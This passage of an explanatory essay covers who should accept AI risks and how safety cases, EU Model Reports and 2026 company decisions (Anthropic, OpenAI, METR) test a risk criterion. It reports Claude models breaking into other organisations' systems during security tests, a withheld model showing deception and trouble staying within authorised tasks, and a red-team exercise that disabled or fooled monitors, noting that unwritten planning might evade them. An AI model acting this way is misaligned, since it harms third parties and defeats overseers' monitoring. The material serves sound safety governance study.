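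But ranked authority does not stop risks from adding up across companies. Each of the 1,000 chains could classify one serious harm a year as a medium risk and leave the decision to a junior manager. The total of 1,000 harms a year might well count as a high risk, but no senior person would ever decide whether to accept it. The Pentagon can add up risks across its own programmes, but the chains are separate companies with no shared management. Someone would have to be given the total, most obviously the developer or a regulator.

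The developer has the better data, but it profits from every deployment and has no mandate from the cyclist. A regulator answers to the public, at least indirectly, and can hear from patients and pharmacists before it sets a limit. It could require the developer to report the total and let the chains decide anything that affects only their own small part of it. Public consultation would be slow and might favour the most vocal participants, so it is better suited to setting the overall limit every few years than to approving each product.

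### The case for making developers responsible

Only the developer can correct the model itself. In the earlier retraining example, the developer could spend £5 million to prevent £12 million of harm a year, but it has no direct reason to do so if the pharmacy chains pay all the damages. Small deployers also lack the staff to test a model properly, and a thousand of them repeating the same tests would waste a lot of effort.

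Several proposals for US law follow this reasoning. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), the developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered it substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could also hold distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) goes further by making developers liable without proof of fault and exempting integrators and deployers. Both bills would void contracts that pass a developer's liability on to its customers. In Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would apply product liability law to AI systems, while the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

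The argument is strongest for dangers that depend little on where a model is deployed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) distinguishes systems that are dangerous because of a specific deployment from general-purpose models whose capabilities pose a threat whatever their intended use. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it would be pointless to ask each company that deploys it, such as a pharmacy chain, whether it accepts that risk.

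### The case for making deployers responsible

The deployer knows who asks the questions and whether a pharmacist reads the answers. In the running example, removing the pharmacist raises the expected number of serious harms from 0.5 to 5 a year. If each harm costs £200,000 and the pharmacist costs £300,000 a year, removing the pharmacist saves £300,000 but adds £900,000 of harm. The chain will keep the pharmacist if it has to pay for that harm, but if the developer pays for all of it, the chain can save £300,000 by dismissing the pharmacist. Holding developers strictly liable while exempting deployers would therefore weaken the safeguard that only the deployer controls.

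Developers also fear unlimited liability for uses they never planned. They might respond by making their models refuse whole subjects or by selling only to large customers, and publishers of open models might stop publishing. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, offered to partly shield developers from lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). This exchange is sensible if the information lets a deployer calculate its own risk. The pharmacy chain could not calculate its risk from a list of training data, because it needs to know how often the model omits a warning and under which conditions the developer measured that rate.

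A deployer can take responsibility only for what it can find out and control. It is fair to hold the chain responsible if it removes the pharmacist, ignores an assumption of use or extends the service to care homes without new tests. But if the developer makes an update overnight without telling anyone, the developer should be held responsible for it, even if the service carries the chain's name.

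## Judging whether the criterion is met, and when to reopen the decision

Whoever is responsible for a risk eventually has to decide whether the evidence meets the criterion. Engineers in many industries set out that evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins et al.) quotes a standard definition, under which the argument has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

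Although a general-purpose model has no defined use, its developer can write a safety case for a narrower situation that it knows, such as one version of the model used by certain people, with certain safeguards, for a few months. The decision then covers only the situation the developer described, and someone has to reopen it when that description is no longer accurate. In 2026, outside reviewers of one such safety case accepted its conclusion but found its argument inadequate.

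### Claim, argument, evidence and scope

A safety case for the invented medication assistant might contain these parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The answers cause at most one serious harm per million questions |
| Scope | One dated version of the assistant, adult customers, 400 medicines, a pharmacist who reads every answer, the next six months |
| Argument | Serious harm requires a dangerous answer, a pharmacist who misses it and a customer who is hurt by it, so the three probabilities multiply |
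| Evidence | At most five dangerous answers to 105,100 real questions; a count of how many planted mistakes the pharmacist misses; records of what happened to customers who received bad advice |

The argument is needed because no single piece of evidence establishes the claim. For instance, a good test of the model's answers provides no evidence about the pharmacist. The chances of error also add up, so three pieces of evidence that each have a 5% chance of being misleading are not enough for 95% confidence in the whole case.

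The scope takes the place of the missing use case. The customers and the list of medicines determine which questions the model will receive, and the pharmacist is the other safeguard. The chain has to predict these conditions only six months ahead.

### The RobotCorp case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains part of a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker. They focused on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its user does not share.

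They chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model was not capable of harmful scheming. RobotCorp could not reuse that safety case because it covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. It also concerned severe harm, which reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Finally, nobody had answered several serious objections to it.

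RobotCorp therefore assures its own configured instance, meaning a model version, the software around it and a set of permissions. It claims that this instance has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. If RobotCorp changes the model version, the software or the permissions, the agent may only propose code, not merge it into the product, until it passes the checks again.

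| Inside the claim | Outside the claim |
|---|---|
| The configured coding agent | The base model as Google supplies it |
| Checks on the code it writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Physical limits on the robots | RobotCorp's corporate departments |
| Monitoring for attacks on other company systems | Laws, regulators and the decision-maker |

The claim also includes harm from people who misuse the agent and from the agent's honest mistakes, but the team left the arguments about both to separate safety cases. The team assigns half of the permitted 1 in 10,000 risk to human malice and a quarter to mistakes, so three quarters of the allowance depends on safety cases that it did not write. The remaining quarter is for scheming, either through the robots' code or directly against RobotCorp's other systems. The draft has not yet divided this quarter between the two routes, and its claim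 about the robots' code already uses all of it.

A company can make almost any safety case succeed by leaving enough out of it. Barrett and colleagues list as a warning sign any argument that becomes coherent only "by narrowing the system boundary". RobotCorp names what its safety case excludes and what it leaves to other safety cases, so a decision-maker can check whether those other cases exist.

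The team could not complete even its own part. It recorded 18 objections to the case but resolved only one, by replacing the part of the argument that the objection had defeated. It had gathered almost no evidence for the new safeguards. To support one claim, for example, RobotCorp would have to plant harmful changes and measure the share it catches before they enter the product. By the 3/p rule, it would have to catch all of about 300 planted changes to show a miss rate of at most 1%.

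The team then changed the decision from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more safeguards and evidence. This was a sensible use of an incomplete case, but the smaller decision still needs a comparison of costs and benefits, which the team had not made.

### What a Model Report has to contain

The EU's code of practice asks for something close to a safety case. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include:

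- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders

Measure 7.3 also requires a developer to document its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, so a developer whose model has no defined use has to write down its guesses.

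The second item on the list is the most useful for reopening a decision, because the company has to commit itself to the conditions in advance. For the pharmacy chain, they follow from the arithmetic. With the pharmacist, the assistant causes half the serious harm that the chain accepts. If nothing else changes, the chain's justification holds until

- the model gives more than 100 dangerous answers per million,
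- the pharmacist misses more than 20% of them, or
- customers ask more than two million questions a year.

But these limits fail if several factors worsen together. A 30% rise in all three would more than double the harm, since 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2, without exceeding any of the individual limits. Reopening the decision whenever any one factor rose by a quarter would keep the total just below its limit, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95.

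The code also lists grounds for updating a Model Report. It applies to model developers, but a deployer could use the same list.

| Ground in the code | Equivalent for the assistant |
|---|---|
| A condition named in the report has come true | The pharmacist misses 20% of dangerous answers |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools change | The assistant gains permission to edit prescriptions |
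| Its use changes | The chain offers it to care homes |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs, even with a similar model | Another chain reports an injury |
| New findings undermine the earlier tests | The judges turn out to have missed half of the dangerous answers |

If the company deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a stronger one in less than a month, or the model is at least as safe as a reference model.

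### Watching for the conditions

Measure 3.5 requires a company to monitor a model after release so that it notices when these conditions arise. It can do this through, for example, user feedback, reporting channels and analysis of how people use the model. If the company runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the chatbot too. It must also normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

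A company must report a serious incident within two days if its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must also tell integrators and users how to report incidents to it, which partly makes up for the lack of a general duty on integrators to inform the developer. But the deadlines run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, so they don't apply to incidents it fails to find.

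Such failures happen even when a company is looking. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of them. In August, while preparing the records for outside evaluators, the company found a fourth incident in that set, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

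The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a longer gap. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a problem with the classifiers meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it retroactively raised an earlier risk rating.

The pharmacy chain can monitor the model's safety with little extra work, because its pharmacist already corrects about 45 dangerous answers a year, or just under four a month. It could reopen the decision after any month with ten or more corrections. At the current rate, this would happen by chance about once in 16 years. If the model gave dangerous answers three times as often, it would happen in about two months out of three. A drop in corrections is harder to interpret, since the model may have improved or the pharmacist may have stopped paying attention. The chain could find out which by planting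 mistakes and checking whether the pharmacist catches them. If it removes the pharmacist, it loses this way of monitoring the model as well as the safeguard.

### Decisions that tested a criterion in 2026

Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

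Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 90% sure the risk is low before opening such a report. If the company's methods always give "low" when the risk is low, but also give "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result should raise the reader's confidence only to 92%. If the methods gave "low" only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same result should raise it to 99%.

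An argument from limited capability also stops holding when a company trains a stronger model. Anthropic listed as limitations in the report that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed, and that abilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also read the model's notes would catch them almost immediately. A model that could plan without writing notes might not be caught this way.

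Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it required no redactions. METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low".

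The clearest refusal of the year came in September, when OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to alignment tests and mentions more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned product, so its standard evidently constrained its decision to some extent. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for deception, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had to meet the same standard.

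OpenAI has since made its procedure more explicit. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), it wrote that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still working on a framework for them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) describes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Separate stages partly compensate for the lack of a defined use, because a company knows far more about its own staff and their tools than about the public.

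| Decision | Criterion | Who judged | Published beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misalignment risk is low | A scale of words | Anthropic, with a later review for METR | The policy, but no probability for "low" |
| Anthropic: automated research threshold | The pace of AI progress | Anthropic, with a later review by METR | Yes, but revised since the previous report |
| OpenAI: no release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal standard for alignment tests | OpenAI | Apparently not |
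| OpenAI: moving a model to the next stage | A review supported by a safety case | OpenAI | Early guidelines in September, stages in November |

In every row, the company that built the model made the decision. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but could not stop anything, and its reviews came about three months or more after the date of the models they covered.

### Confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would rather have developers just collect evidence. Language models increase the risk of paper safety because they can write a fluent case that nobody at the company understands. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review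 of the misalignment assessment, although Claude is the model family being assessed. Such a review may find real mistakes, but a favourable one should carry very little weight.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case begins with the first design decisions and gathers evidence about hazards throughout, rather than being written at the end as a defence. Barrett and colleagues go further and require a search for counter-arguments. They looked for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, by checking each step of the argument, looking for awkward facts that had been left out, and comparing the case with advice from other fields. In British government guidance on disloyal employees, they found two dangers that the RobotCorp draft had missed, namely that the agent might manipulate staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

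They also propose tests for the decision-maker who signs. That person would have to explain the case in their own words, defend it without help from an AI system, and predict what would follow if a piece of evidence turned out to be weak. The team did not try these tests on anyone.

The search for defeaters evidently worked, since it led RobotCorp to reverse its decision to deploy and keep working. However, RobotCorp had no investors or launch date. At a real company, the people who search for defeaters should not benefit from finding none. Some AI researchers suggest a separate "risk case" that argues against release, but Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that method, according to Feakins and colleagues.

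### Unknown hazards and an immature technology

No safety case can list hazards that nobody has imagined. One of RobotCorp's open objections is that working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and the team concedes that more evidence can't resolve this objection. The practical response is to limit the damage if the safety claim is wrong, by having the claim expire after three months and preparing to withdraw the agent's code.

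A fast shutdown is useful only if the fault is also detected fast. OpenAI can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pharmacy assistant answers a question about every 32 seconds, so it would send roughly one more answer after the order. But if the chain discovers a fault from its monthly count of corrections, the assistant may already have answered more than 80,000 questions.

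The complaint that safety cases suit only mature technologies is partly right. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment test scores, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before companies make any that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

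Britain introduced formal safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, when the industry was less than ten years old, so engineers can write them before a technology is mature. But nuclear engineers understood their reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model. An honest AI developer may often conclude, as RobotCorp did, that the evidence does not yet support deployment. A safety case is still valuable if the developer is willing to accept that conclusion.

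### Signs of a bad criterion

Readers without technical knowledge can spot some faults in a criterion, such as a missing unit of exposure. A rating of "low" has no unit at all. RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to three months and so amounts to about 1 in 2,500 a year. It also stays the same whether the company sells ten robots or 10,000, and Barrett and colleagues note that nobody derived the figure from anything.

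A criterion also needs a named person who applies it and can refuse to approve a launch. The criterion will have little effect, however it is worded, if the only person who can delay a launch has a bonus that depends on it. Under the EU's code, a company is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or products.

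Before testing starts, that person should be able to describe a result that would stop the release. If the company would respond to any bad result by adding a safeguard or a longer explanation and then releasing the model, it has no criterion for accepting risk.

The hardest fault to judge is revising the criterion after the results are known. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's current policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company sometimes needs to change its rule when it learns something new. It can help outsiders judge the change by publishing the result under both the old and new rules.

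Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant gives 150 dangerous answers per million, which is over the limit of 100, and the chain then raises the limit to 200. The original criterion of one serious harm per million questions would allow this if a new study showed that the pharmacist misses only 5% of dangerous answers instead of 10%. But the chain should have planned the study before it saw the result of 150, and it should have been ready to lower the limit to 50 if the study had found that the pharmacist misses 20%.
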